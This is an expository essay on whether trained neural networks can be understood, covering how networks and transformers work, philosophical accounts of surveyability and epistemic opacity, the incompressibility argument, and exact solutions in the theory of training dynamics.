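# Can trained neural networks be understood? Interpretability and surveyable behaviour

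## What a trained neural network is and why its behaviour is hard to explain

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure called training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Such networks recognise images, play board games and produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Programmers write the training procedure but do not choose the numbers themselves. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Their paper surveys interpretability, the study of why a trained model gives the outputs it does, in terms people can follow. Anyone with a copy of a network can look up every number in it, but nobody can explain in a few pages why a large one behaves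 as it does.

### Neurons, weights and layers

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, named for its loose resemblance to a nerve cell. The neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and often a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, though people often call both "weights".

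A common choice of nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If a neuron with weights 2 and −1 receives the inputs 3 and 4, the weighted sum is 6 − 4 = 2 and the activation is 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and the activation is 0. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without a nonlinear function, many layers of neurons could compute no more than a single layer.

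Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the network's input, and each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, which is misleading here because anyone running the network can print their activations.

### How training sets the weights

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into a trained network: an architecture (the layout of neurons and connections), a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on the data are from the desired ones. The usual learning rule is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way:

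new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

A network with a single weight, w, illustrates the rule. Its output is w times its input, and its only training example pairs the input 2 with the desired output 6. Training starts from an arbitrary value, say w = 1. The output is then 2 and the loss, taken as the squared error, is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss at this point is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so with η = 0.05 the weight moves to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. Further steps bring w close to 3, where the loss is zero. In a real network, the same rule adjusts millions or billions of weights at once, from random starting values, over a vast number of examples.

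A plain loss function depends only on the network's outputs. A tidy set of weights and a messy set that give the same outputs therefore have the same loss, and nothing in the loss makes gradient descent more likely to end at the tidy one.

### A network of two hidden units

A network with two hidden neurons can compute the distance between two numbers x and y. One neuron computes ReLU(x − y), the other computes ReLU(y − x), and the output is their sum. For the input (3, 5), the activations are ReLU(−2) = 0 and ReLU(2) = 2, so the output is 2. For (5, 3), the activations are swapped and the output is again 2. One sentence completely explains this network: the first neuron gives the difference when x is larger, the second gives it when y is larger, and each is zero otherwise.

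Now take away the labels and let the weights be slightly off, as they would be after training:

p = ReLU(0.52a − 0.49b)
q = ReLU(−2.03a + 1.98b)
output = 1.97p + 0.51q

This is nearly the same network, but few readers would see a distance in it at a glance. It helps to know that ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c. One can therefore divide a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and multiply its outgoing weight by the same number, and the network's output does not change. Doing so with 0.52 for p and 2.03 for q gives, after rounding, ReLU(a − 0.94b) and ReLU(−a + 0.98b), with outgoing weights of 1.02 and 1.04. At this point the distance suggests itself. It is still a guess, and a few inputs put it to the test:

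| Input (a, b) | True distance | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 2 | 1.94 |
| (5, 3) | 2 | 2.23 |
| (96, 100) | 4 | 3.40 |
| (100, 100) | 0 | 5.91 |

The guess is roughly right for small numbers that are far apart, and wrong for large numbers that are equal. At (96, 100) both neurons are active, which never happens in the clean version. Even with only six weights, it is unclear whether we can explain the network by saying "it computes the distance" and treating the errors as noise, or whether a proper explanation has to cover the errors too.

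The same thing happens in trained networks. *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, published in January 2026. One of them has ten weights, and its task amounts to finding which of two numbers is smaller. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's researchers rescaled its neurons in the way just described and wrote down a cleaned-up version that is always right and has only +1 and −1 as weights. The trained weights have the same signs as the clean ones, but most only approximate the pattern.

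### Recurrent networks and transformers

ARC's ten-weight network is recurrent, meaning that it takes in a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a short list of activations, the hidden state, and at every step computes a new one from the old state and the next item:

new state = ReLU(W × old state + V × next item)

W and V are tables of weights that stay the same from step to step, so even a few weights can act many times, each time on the results of the previous step. A separate set of weights turns the final state into the output.

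Large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a long list of numbers, the embedding, and this list is the start of the residual stream: a running total, one for each position in the text, to which every layer adds something. A standard layer has two parts. Its attention part moves information between positions, so that the list for one word can pick up material from earlier words. Its MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron) treats each position separately and is an ordinary network of the kind described above, with weighted sums, a nonlinear function and weighted sums again. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

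h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. At any depth the stream is therefore the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. After the last layer, one more table of weights converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. To write text, the system picks a token by these scores, appends it and runs the whole computation again.

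Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, considered a transformer with all its layers removed. Such a network can only predict the next token from the present one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". Using any more of the text requires the layers. Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that one can rotate the residual stream, as one rotates the axes of a graph, and adjust the surrounding weights to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A single number in the stream therefore has no fixed meaning, for much the same reason that the size of one weight in the two-neuron network had none. Many different sets of numbers describe the same computation, and they expected that the fastest set to run would seldom be the easiest for a person to reason about.

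### The size of current models

In November 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for others to run, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model is a further-trained version of the company's earlier Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, according to the model card of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Only 104 billion of these parameters are used for any one token, because nearly every layer holds 896 MLPs, or "experts", and selects sixteen of them for each token. Reading all the parameters at one per second, without a break, would take almost 89,000 years. The design also departs from the textbook equations above. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), describes changes to attention and to the way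 information passes from layer to layer.

### Open to inspection, and still unexplained

Researchers can inspect all of this, at least in a model with published weights. Simon and colleagues write of deep learning in general that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", since researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value. They attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, made a similar observation when it announced one of its interpretability papers. Researchers understand exactly the simple arithmetic that each neuron does. They can also silence or stimulate any neuron and watch the effect, which no neuroscientist can do with a whole brain. But they don't understand why all that arithmetic results in the behaviour they see.

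In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) contrast the code that defines a neural network with the trained network. Fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines in an ordinary course. The trained network consists of millions of weights, and neither Lillicrap nor Kording nor anyone they knew felt able to explain how it distinguished cats from dogs.

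Lillicrap and Kording base their explanation on compressibility. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, despite a long history of instructional books. Any short list leaves out many other rules that would still improve one's play. Knowledge of the everyday world is also hard to compress. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and one in a famous song is red, but no general principle lets us derive these facts. A network that uses such facts has to store them, and a full description of the network has to include them. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, the compressed networks they knew of for one standard image-recognition task still had around 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand those either.

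The argument is a good one against a short description that could replace the whole network, but it has less force against a short account of one behaviour or of how the network stores and retrieves facts. A library's cataloguing system can be described on a page even though the contents of its books cannot. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allowed that somebody might one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks compactly.

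The mathematician Alan Turing expected this situation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed writing a program for something like a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He remarked that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas a programmer in ordinary computing aims at a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He thought the remark would apply most strongly to the later education of a machine whose initial design was well tried, which is a fair description of a transformer late in its training. Turing also asked how a machine's rules could change if they are supposed to fix everything it does. He answered that the rules that change are of a more modest, temporary kind. In present-day terms, training changes the weights while the gradient-descent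 rule stays the same.

Turing added that the teacher may still be able, to some extent, to predict the pupil's behaviour. Someone can know what a machine will do without knowing what goes on inside it, or the reverse, and approaches to understanding trained networks differ in which kind of knowledge they aim for.

### Three routes to understanding

Structural theory starts from the architecture, the data and the training rule, and would give mathematical laws for whole classes of networks, such as how fast their error falls as they grow or train for longer. Simulation runs the network, or a stand-in for it, and would give its output on any input someone tries. Mechanistic analysis takes one trained network apart and would explain what its parts do and how they interact to produce its behaviour.

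For the distance network, structural theory would have to show why training on distances tends to produce two opposed neurons. Simulation gives the table of four inputs and outputs. Mechanistic analysis explains that p responds when a is the larger number and q when b is, with some treatment of the cases where this fails. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides mechanistic analysis into steps: break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. If the test fails, the researcher looks for a better way to divide the network or a better hypothesis. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), which argues for more research on training, says that most mechanistic work establishes what computations a model performs but leaves open why they developed.

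One can estimate how often a network is right by running it on many random inputs and counting the correct answers, or try to deduce the same figure from its weights. ARC calls a deduced figure a mechanistic estimate. For the ten-weight network, ARC's researchers obtained one with a handful of operations, whereas counting would have taken tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

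## What it means for behaviour to be surveyable

A patient person could check ARC's estimate for the ten-weight network with pencil and paper. Philosophers of mathematics call reasoning surveyable if a person can take it in and check it, and they have long disagreed about how much this matters. Similarly, a network's behaviour is surveyable if there is an account of it that a person can take in as a whole, check, and use to predict what the network will do.

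### Proofs that a person can take in

In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that "a mathematical proof must be surveyable". He never explained the German word, *übersichtlich*. Sluga, in *Our grammar lacks surveyability*, suspects that he was thinking of proofs one can lay out as a diagram on a sheet of paper. According to *Surveyability and Mathematical Certainty* (2017), the remark means that something can be called a proof only if people can agree "by mere observation" on whether it has the right structure. The article adds that nobody uses the word "proof" so strictly. Floyd (2023), in *"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing*, finds that all three thinkers shared the concern that one person must be able to communicate a proof and another to reproduce it with certainty.

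Wittgenstein also complained, in the *Philosophical Investigations*, that our grammar, meaning the entire pattern of how people use words, lacks surveyability. He thought we need a "surveyable representation" of it, which would give us the understanding that consists in "seeing connections". Sluga explains the idea with an example from Wittgenstein's notebook of 1914, in which a Paris court used dolls to represent a car accident. Everyone in a courtroom can see all of such a model at once. Nobody saw the accident that way, because it was over in a moment and each witness stood somewhere else. The model stands in for the accident without making the accident itself surveyable. It leaves out what does not matter, and may also leave out something that does. On Sluga's reading, Wittgenstein's remedy was to build several models of any unsurveyable whole and to learn both from where they fit and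 from where they don't.

Like the accident, the weights of a large network can't be surveyed. But there may be surveyable representations of the network that are good enough for a given purpose.

Mathematicians met the problem in 1976, when Appel and Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. As Thomas states the theorem in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, four colours are enough to colour any map of connected countries so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Appel and Haken listed configurations, at least one of which must appear in any smallest counterexample. They then showed that each configuration is "reducible", meaning that no smallest counterexample can contain it. They recalled that the use of a computer dismayed mathematicians who had not followed the work leading up to the proof.

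The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem is not surveyable. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) gives his definition, on which a proof is surveyable if and only if members of the mathematical community can definitively check it by hand. Nobody can check by hand in a reasonable time that more than a thousand configurations are reducible. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Appel and Haken did survey all the configurations, using a computer to do it.

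The part of the proof that people did by hand was not much easier to check. Appel and Haken used 487 rules to show that the list of configurations is complete, and a later paper on the theorem, *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), remarks that apparently nobody has independently checked them all. By Tymoczko's standard, human reasoning can also be unsurveyable if there is enough of it.

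Bassler, in *The surveyability of mathematical proof* (2006), distinguishes local from global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can follow each of its steps, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp it as a whole. Lamberov, in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (2024), adds a "mesoscopic" kind in between, where a reader uses geometric intuition to grasp elementary steps in groups.

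A recent proof shows how far apart Bassler's two demands can be. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof runs to about 15,000 pages and the checked version to 43.1 million lines. The theorem is now certain, but nobody will ever take in its whole proof. People can instead read a 350-page overview by four mathematicians, which Scientific American (2015) described as the short version. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value.

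### Opaque computations

In 2004 Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, raised a similar worry about computer simulations, calling them epistemically opaque because most of their steps cannot be inspected directly. Under his more general 2009 definition, which Beisbart quotes, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

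Opacity in this sense is always relative to someone. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a time limit, so that a process is opaque if the person who has to make the decision cannot follow the steps from input to output in time. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that such accounts always attribute opacity to some limitation of the person, although some of it has other sources. Neural networks qualify as opaque in any case because, as Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea*, nobody can follow their computations within a reasonable time, either during training or afterwards.

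Beisbart argues that Humphreys faces a dilemma over what counts as a relevant element, because one can divide the same computation coarsely or finely. If the elements of a model such as Kimi K3 are its 93 layers, a person can know nearly all there is to know about them. If they are single multiplications, there are roughly a hundred billion for every token, but it is doubtful that any one of them is relevant.

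Juan Durán and Nico Formanek tried to repair the definition in 2018 by going back to Tymoczko. They treat a computation as a justification, an argument from assumptions to a result, and call it opaque to anyone who cannot survey all of its steps. Beisbart simplifies this to say that a computation is opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand. This removes the dilemma, because however the work is divided up, no person could check all of it. For a trained network, though, the repaired definition addresses the wrong worry, since someone who asks why a chatbot refused a request seldom doubts that the arithmetic was done correctly.

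Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation and has checked each step. She knows that a variable exceeded 1 at some step and that other variables had certain values one step earlier. She may still not grasp that those earlier values are the *reason* it exceeded 1, and she may be unable to say what would have happened if one of the steps had gone differently. She would then have knowledge without understanding. Both matter to opacity, which Beisbart defines as the degree to which people find it hard to know and to understand why a method's outcomes arise.

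A real climate model shows the same gap. HadCM3 predicted that the global sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists know the model's equations and starting state, and they have good grounds for thinking that the program solves the equations properly. In that sense they know why the figure is 0.44. But if somebody changes the treatment of clouds, they will find it extremely hard to work out how the figure will change without running the simulation again. Even a system with simple rules can be hard to understand. Beisbart's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by rules a child can learn, but whose patterns are very difficult to explain.

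### Kinds of transparency

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that a person may have of a program:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program as a whole carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one particular occasion when the program ran, on that machine and with those data.

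A person can have any of these without the others. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody would find that fault by reading the program. Cosmologists used two standard software packages to implement the same model. They knew what the packages were supposed to compute, but discovered errors in the code only when they compared the results.

Trained networks lack functional transparency. The algorithm used to train them is well understood, but the algorithm they learn is not. Creel writes that someone who had the weights could trace how every neuron responds to an image, at least in a smaller network. They would still not know why the network classifies the image correctly or how much each neuron contributes.

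Some years earlier, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton had sorted transparency differently, by whether it applies to the whole model, its parts, or the training procedure (*The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, 2016). A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which Lipton explains as being able to take the inputs and parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation "admits an intuitive explanation". Algorithmic transparency concerns training. One can prove that training a linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, will arrive at a unique solution, but one cannot prove this for deep networks.

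Simulatability depends on a model's size, not its type. A linear model with enough inputs is not simulatable, nor is a deep enough decision tree, but a compact neural network may be. Even when a model is decomposable, its parts can be misread. Lipton notes that the weight a linear model gives to vaccination when predicting flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has access to facts such as old age. A person who reads the weight in isolation may therefore get the effect of vaccination backwards.

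Later writers use Lipton's terms somewhat differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), algorithmic transparency means that the mathematical path from input to output is fully open, which is true of any network with published weights. The nesting fails on Lipton's original definitions. The distance network with two hidden neurons is simulatable, since anyone can do its six multiplications. But it is not algorithmically transparent, because one can rescale its neurons in endlessly many ways without changing the output, so training has no unique solution to find.

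Creel raises a further objection to simulatability. A person who steps through one calculation follows only one path from input to output, and it may happen to be an easy one, such as the path to an error message. No one can step through every possible input, so to anticipate what a system will do, a person needs to know how its parts work together.

### A test in four parts

For judging an account of a network's behaviour, the useful content of these definitions comes down to four questions.

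1. How long is the account? Bassler's global surveyability and Lipton's simulatability both depend on how much a person can hold in view.
2. Can a person check it? Tymoczko required this of proofs. For a network the check may be a derivation from the weights or an experiment, as long as someone other than the author can repeat it.
3. Which new cases does it predict? Susan knew every step of one run and could not say what would happen in another.
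4. How large is its error? Courtroom models leave things out, and the user of an account has to know how far its predictions miss, and on which inputs.

The distance network with slightly wrong weights, whose output was 1.97p + 0.51q, can serve as an example. One account of it is the sentence "it computes the distance between a and b". Multiplying out the weights yields a longer account, which for positive inputs has three cases:

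- If a is less than 0.942b, only q is active and the output is 1.0098b − 1.0353a.
- If a lies between 0.942b and 0.975b, both neurons are active and the output is 0.0445b − 0.0109a.
- If a is more than 0.975b, only p is active and the output is 1.0244a − 0.9653b.

| | "It computes the distance" | Three formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One sentence | Three formulas and two thresholds |
| How a person checks it | Trying some inputs | Multiplying out six weights |
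| Prediction for (200, 200) | 0 | 11.82 |
| Error on that case | 11.82 | None |

The short account has some use. For the input (20, 5), it gives 15 and the network gives 15.66, a difference many users could accept. But they would need to know that the error on equal inputs is about 6% of the inputs' size, so it grows as they do. Anyone who has the three formulas can see why the error grows this way.

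Exact accounts of this sort soon become impossible. Each neuron is either active or not, so a layer of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of activity, or about 10³⁰. Many of them may never occur, but a list of the rest could still be far too long to read. A statement like "the model predicts the next token" is short and true of most language models, but hardly anyone could use it to tell which token will come next. How much error or length is acceptable depends on the purpose. The four questions also need different kinds of evidence. Some researchers measure understanding by the length of a proof, but only experiments can show whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour.

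### The argument from incompressibility

Perhaps no account of a large network can be both short and accurate. The mathematician John von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, suggested that the simplest description of a complex automaton may be the automaton itself. He treated an automaton's elements as "black boxes" with well-defined outward behaviour so that he could concentrate on how they work together. One line of algebra describes a neuron in a neural network, so whatever resists description must lie in how the neurons are combined. Humphreys considered a similar possibility when he took up the vision scientist David Marr's idea that some problems are solved by many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description".

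The contrast that Lillicrap and Kording draw between tic-tac-toe, with its three rules, and Go gives a reason to believe this of trained networks. One can set out their argument as follows:

1. To understand a system, people need a compact account of it.
2. A system that performs a complex task well must contain the knowledge that the task requires.
3. For tasks such as playing Go or recognising everyday objects, that knowledge cannot be compressed very far.
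4. An account that leaves out much of this knowledge cannot perform the task well.
5. Therefore no compact account captures a system that performs such a task well, and people cannot understand the system.

Lillicrap and Kording base the first premise on experience. They write that compactness has been necessary "at least so far" and leave open whether people or other intelligent beings might one day reason about systems that lack it. The second premise is hard to dispute, although a system could look up some of its knowledge instead of storing it.

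The argument depends mostly on its third premise. To support it, Lillicrap and Kording point to the failure of short lists of rules for Go and to the number of possible games. They put that number above 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸, so ruling out half of the games barely helps. But the evidence that no compact account of Go exists is that nobody has found one. Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for a proof that some trained networks are impossible to understand, which implies that they don't have one yet.

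A million on-off switches have 2 to the power of 1,000,000 settings, but there are fewer than 2 to the power of 1,001 descriptions with at most 1,000 binary digits, so almost all settings have no description that short. This does not prove that trained networks lack short descriptions, because training does not produce settings at random, and the ones it reaches may be among the exceptions.

### Lossy accounts and particular questions

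The fourth premise is about accounts that could do the network's job, and many useful accounts could not. Physicists cannot follow every atom in a gas, but they can predict a great deal about it from its temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording reject this comparison for brains because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of its whole history. They conclude that no compact model of the brain's computations could work in domains as complicated as the everyday world, but they allow that a lossy model, one that discards information, might help predict something narrower, such as eye movements.

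A narrower account is often enough to make behaviour surveyable. A reader can learn from an account when a network will mistake a cat for a dog, even if the account could not be used to recognise cats. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, recalls a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers draw a map of an empire at full scale, and later generations find it useless. A map is useful because it contains less than the territory. If its premises hold, the incompressibility argument does establish that short accounts of large networks will have errors. The fourth question of the test therefore can't be avoided, and an explanation should count for little if its author has not measured its error.

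How short an account can be also depends on what someone wants to know. Beisbart and Räz observe that people ask diverse explanatory questions about machine learning, which may call for different kinds of explanation. An applicant may ask why a bank's system refused one particular loan, and a regulator may ask which factors matter to its decisions in general. Sometimes the answer lies outside the weights. Creel gives the example of risk scores that some courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If the scores rely on prior arrests, and the police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crime, the scores will be biased. A person can state that explanation in a sentence, but could not have found it by reading the algorithm or the code. Lillicrap and Kording offer a compact explanation of how a network came about, in terms of its architecture, loss and learning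 rule.

The drawback of dividing things up in this way is that ten good answers to ten questions about a network may leave out a behaviour that nobody thought to ask about, and one couldn't tell from the answers that anything was missing. Wittgenstein described a similar difficulty in philosophy, which he compared to the geography of a country for which one has only "a map of isolated bits".

Networks generalise, meaning that they do well on inputs they were not trained on, and this is a further reason to doubt that they are simply incompressible. Suppose someone labels a million photographs "cat" or "dog" by tossing a coin. A large enough network could memorise the labels, but on new photographs labelled the same way it would be right only half the time. A network that does much better than chance on new photographs must be using some regularity that connects them with the old ones. Beisbart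 and Räz describe a theoretical proposal along these lines, by Naftali Tishby and colleagues, which explains good generalisation by a trade-off between accurate predictions and a compressed representation of the input.

Generalisation guarantees a description of a network's behaviour that is shorter than a list of every possible input with its output, but the network's own weights already are such a description. It doesn't guarantee a much shorter one in terms that people understand. A Go program, for example, generalises very well to positions it has never seen, and there is still no short book that would let a reader play as well. Whether such a description exists may differ from one behaviour to another within the same network.

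### Is there a fact about what a network has learned?

Demichelis argues that, whatever a network's size, there is no settled criterion for saying what its parts stand for, which people have to do to explain it. In the article's example, nobody can say what the number 0.42 means at neuron 456. The argument draws on the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point at a rabbit. The word might mean the rabbit, its ears or the position it is in. The same uncertainty arises when a network is trained. One image classifier learned to identify wolves by snow, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow.

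Demichelis also draws on Wittgenstein, who argued that people learn words from examples of their use, and that any rule for applying a word would need a further rule for its own application, and so on without end. Engineers turned to machine learning because they could not write such rules down. Demichelis therefore considers it hopeless to look for the rule by which a system calls one thing a cat and another a dog, and recommends settling for partial interpretations.

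Other kinds of model share this difficulty. A forum post titled *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* gives the example of a small causal diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, both of which make the pavement wet. If the labels are replaced with random strings, the mathematics stays the same, but the diagram no longer looks easy to read. Readers had assumed that the node called "rain" tracks rain because of its name. One commenter replied that size still matters, since five unlabelled parts are easier to work out than five thousand.

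The objection is right that a label proves nothing, but some labels are still better than others. "This system responds to wolves" and "this system responds to snow" give different predictions for a wolf on grass and for a snowy field with no animal in it, and anyone can test them by showing the system both pictures. Demichelis's own example depends on someone having found out that the classifier relied on snow.

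Quine gave harder cases, which no amount of pointing could settle. "Gavagai" might mean a rabbit or all the connected parts of a rabbit, and wherever one is present, so is the other. If two descriptions of a neuron are related in that way, they yield the same predictions for every input. The choice between them may matter to a theory of meaning, but it does not affect whether the network's behaviour is surveyable.

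The regress of rules does not rule out an explanation either. People can disagree about how to extend a word to a new case, but a network with fixed weights assigns definite scores to any input, so we can check whether a proposed rule agrees with them and count how often it fails. Not every explanation needs names, either. For example, the three formulas for the distance network are exact whether or not anyone calls the result a distance.

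The objection now amounts only to a practical warning. A researcher who calls a neuron a tree detector after testing it on photographs does not yet know how it will respond to drawings, or to photographs of things that resemble trees, such as broccoli.

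## Mathematical theories of training and what they predict

Lillicrap and Kording thought that the rules of training are much simpler than the networks they produce. If so, mathematics might show what all networks trained by those rules have in common, without anyone examining a particular network's weights. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that a structural theory of this kind is emerging, which they proposed to call "learning mechanics". It would describe how weights move under gradients, much as mechanics in physics describes how objects move under forces. They compare its relationship to mechanistic analysis with that of physics to biology.

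They offer five lines of evidence:

- Some simplified networks have exact mathematical solutions.
- Networks become easier to analyse in the limit of infinite size.
- Simple laws fit aggregate measurements, such as the loss.
- Theory can guide the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that people fix before training, such as the learning rate.
- Networks that differ in design and training data often show the same regularities.

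The obstacle, in their view, is complexity, not opacity. Researchers write the equation of motion themselves, since it is the gradient-descent rule, but each weight's step depends on the current values of the others, mostly in nonlinear ways, and nobody has a simple mathematical description of photographs or text. Better instruments would help with opacity, but to deal with complexity, theorists have to find a few quantities that behave simply even though the individual weights don't.

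### A network with an exact solution

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them. Such a network can compute only what a single layer can, but its training is complicated because the output depends on products of weights from the two layers.

Suppose the inputs stand for animals and plants, and the outputs for their properties. Such data contain strong patterns that involve many items, such as animals moving and plants having roots, and weak ones, such as canaries being yellow. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique of linear algebra, splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength s. The network has its own strength for each pattern, u = ab, where a measures how strongly the first layer passes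 the pattern to the hidden neurons and b measures how strongly the second layer passes it to the output. The network learns the pattern as u grows from near zero to s.

Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated, that the learning steps are very small, and that the starting weights already line up with the patterns. The patterns then don't interfere with one another, and gradient descent gives for each of them

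τ da/dt = b(s − ab)
τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here t is training time, and τ is a constant that is larger the smaller the learning rate. The growth of a is proportional to b, and the growth of b to a, so both are slow while both are small. If a and b start out equal they stay equal, which makes a² and b² both equal to u. The product rule, du/dt = a db/dt + b da/dt, then gives

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

To solve this, one moves everything that contains u to one side and uses the identity 1/(u(s − u)) = (1/s)(1/u + 1/(s − u)). Integrating from the starting value u₀ gives the time it takes to reach any u, and rearranging gives u at any time:

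t = (τ/2s) × ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]
u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

A graph of u against time looks like a stretched S. At first u grows exponentially, but from so small a value that the curve seems flat. It then climbs steeply, fastest where u is half of s, and levels off as the remaining error s − u shrinks. With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, a strong pattern (s = 4) and a weak one (s = 1) develop like this:

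| Time | u for s = 4 | u for s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 |

The network half-learns a pattern in a time of (τ/2s) × ln(s/u₀ − 1), which is 1.04 for the strong pattern and 3.45 for the weak one. The factor 1/s alone would make the strong pattern four times faster, but the logarithm reduces the ratio to 3.3 because the strong pattern has to grow to a larger value. With a starting value of u₀ = 0.000001, the times are 1.90 and 6.91 and the ratio is 3.6. The ratio approaches 4 as u₀ shrinks.

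This explains why a network's error can stay almost constant for a long time and then drop suddenly. The network has been learning the pattern at an exponential rate all along, and nothing special happens at the moment of the drop. The theory also predicts that a network with fewer hidden neurons than there are patterns ends up keeping only the strongest patterns.

Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with nonlinear neurons on the same task, which had 32 inputs with 1,000 properties each. Its learning curves came reasonably close to the formula, but the researchers warned that the agreement is "likely to be problem dependent". Simon and colleagues review later experiments in which nonlinear networks often learned simpler functions before more complex ones, the same order as in the formula but without its exact timing.

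### Infinitely wide networks

Theorists of deep learning let the number of neurons in each layer go to infinity, much as physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles and use it for gases in real containers. The result depends on how the network scales down the sum over these neurons to keep its output finite.

In a network with a layer of 10,000 neurons, how much each neuron has to shift to change the output by 1 depends on how the network scales the neurons' sum. If it divides the sum by 100, the square root of the width, each neuron has to shift by only 0.01, compared with 1 if it divides by 10,000. With the first scaling, the shifts become negligible as the width grows, so the hidden neurons keep responding to inputs almost exactly as they did at their random starting values. Theorists call this regime lazy and say that its features are frozen. With the second scaling,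 which gives the rich regime, the neurons adapt to the data.

For lazy networks, theorists can calculate the average error on new data quite accurately from the architecture and the data. But practical networks change their features, and the lazy theory often overestimates how much data they need. The rich regime is closer to practice but much harder to solve.

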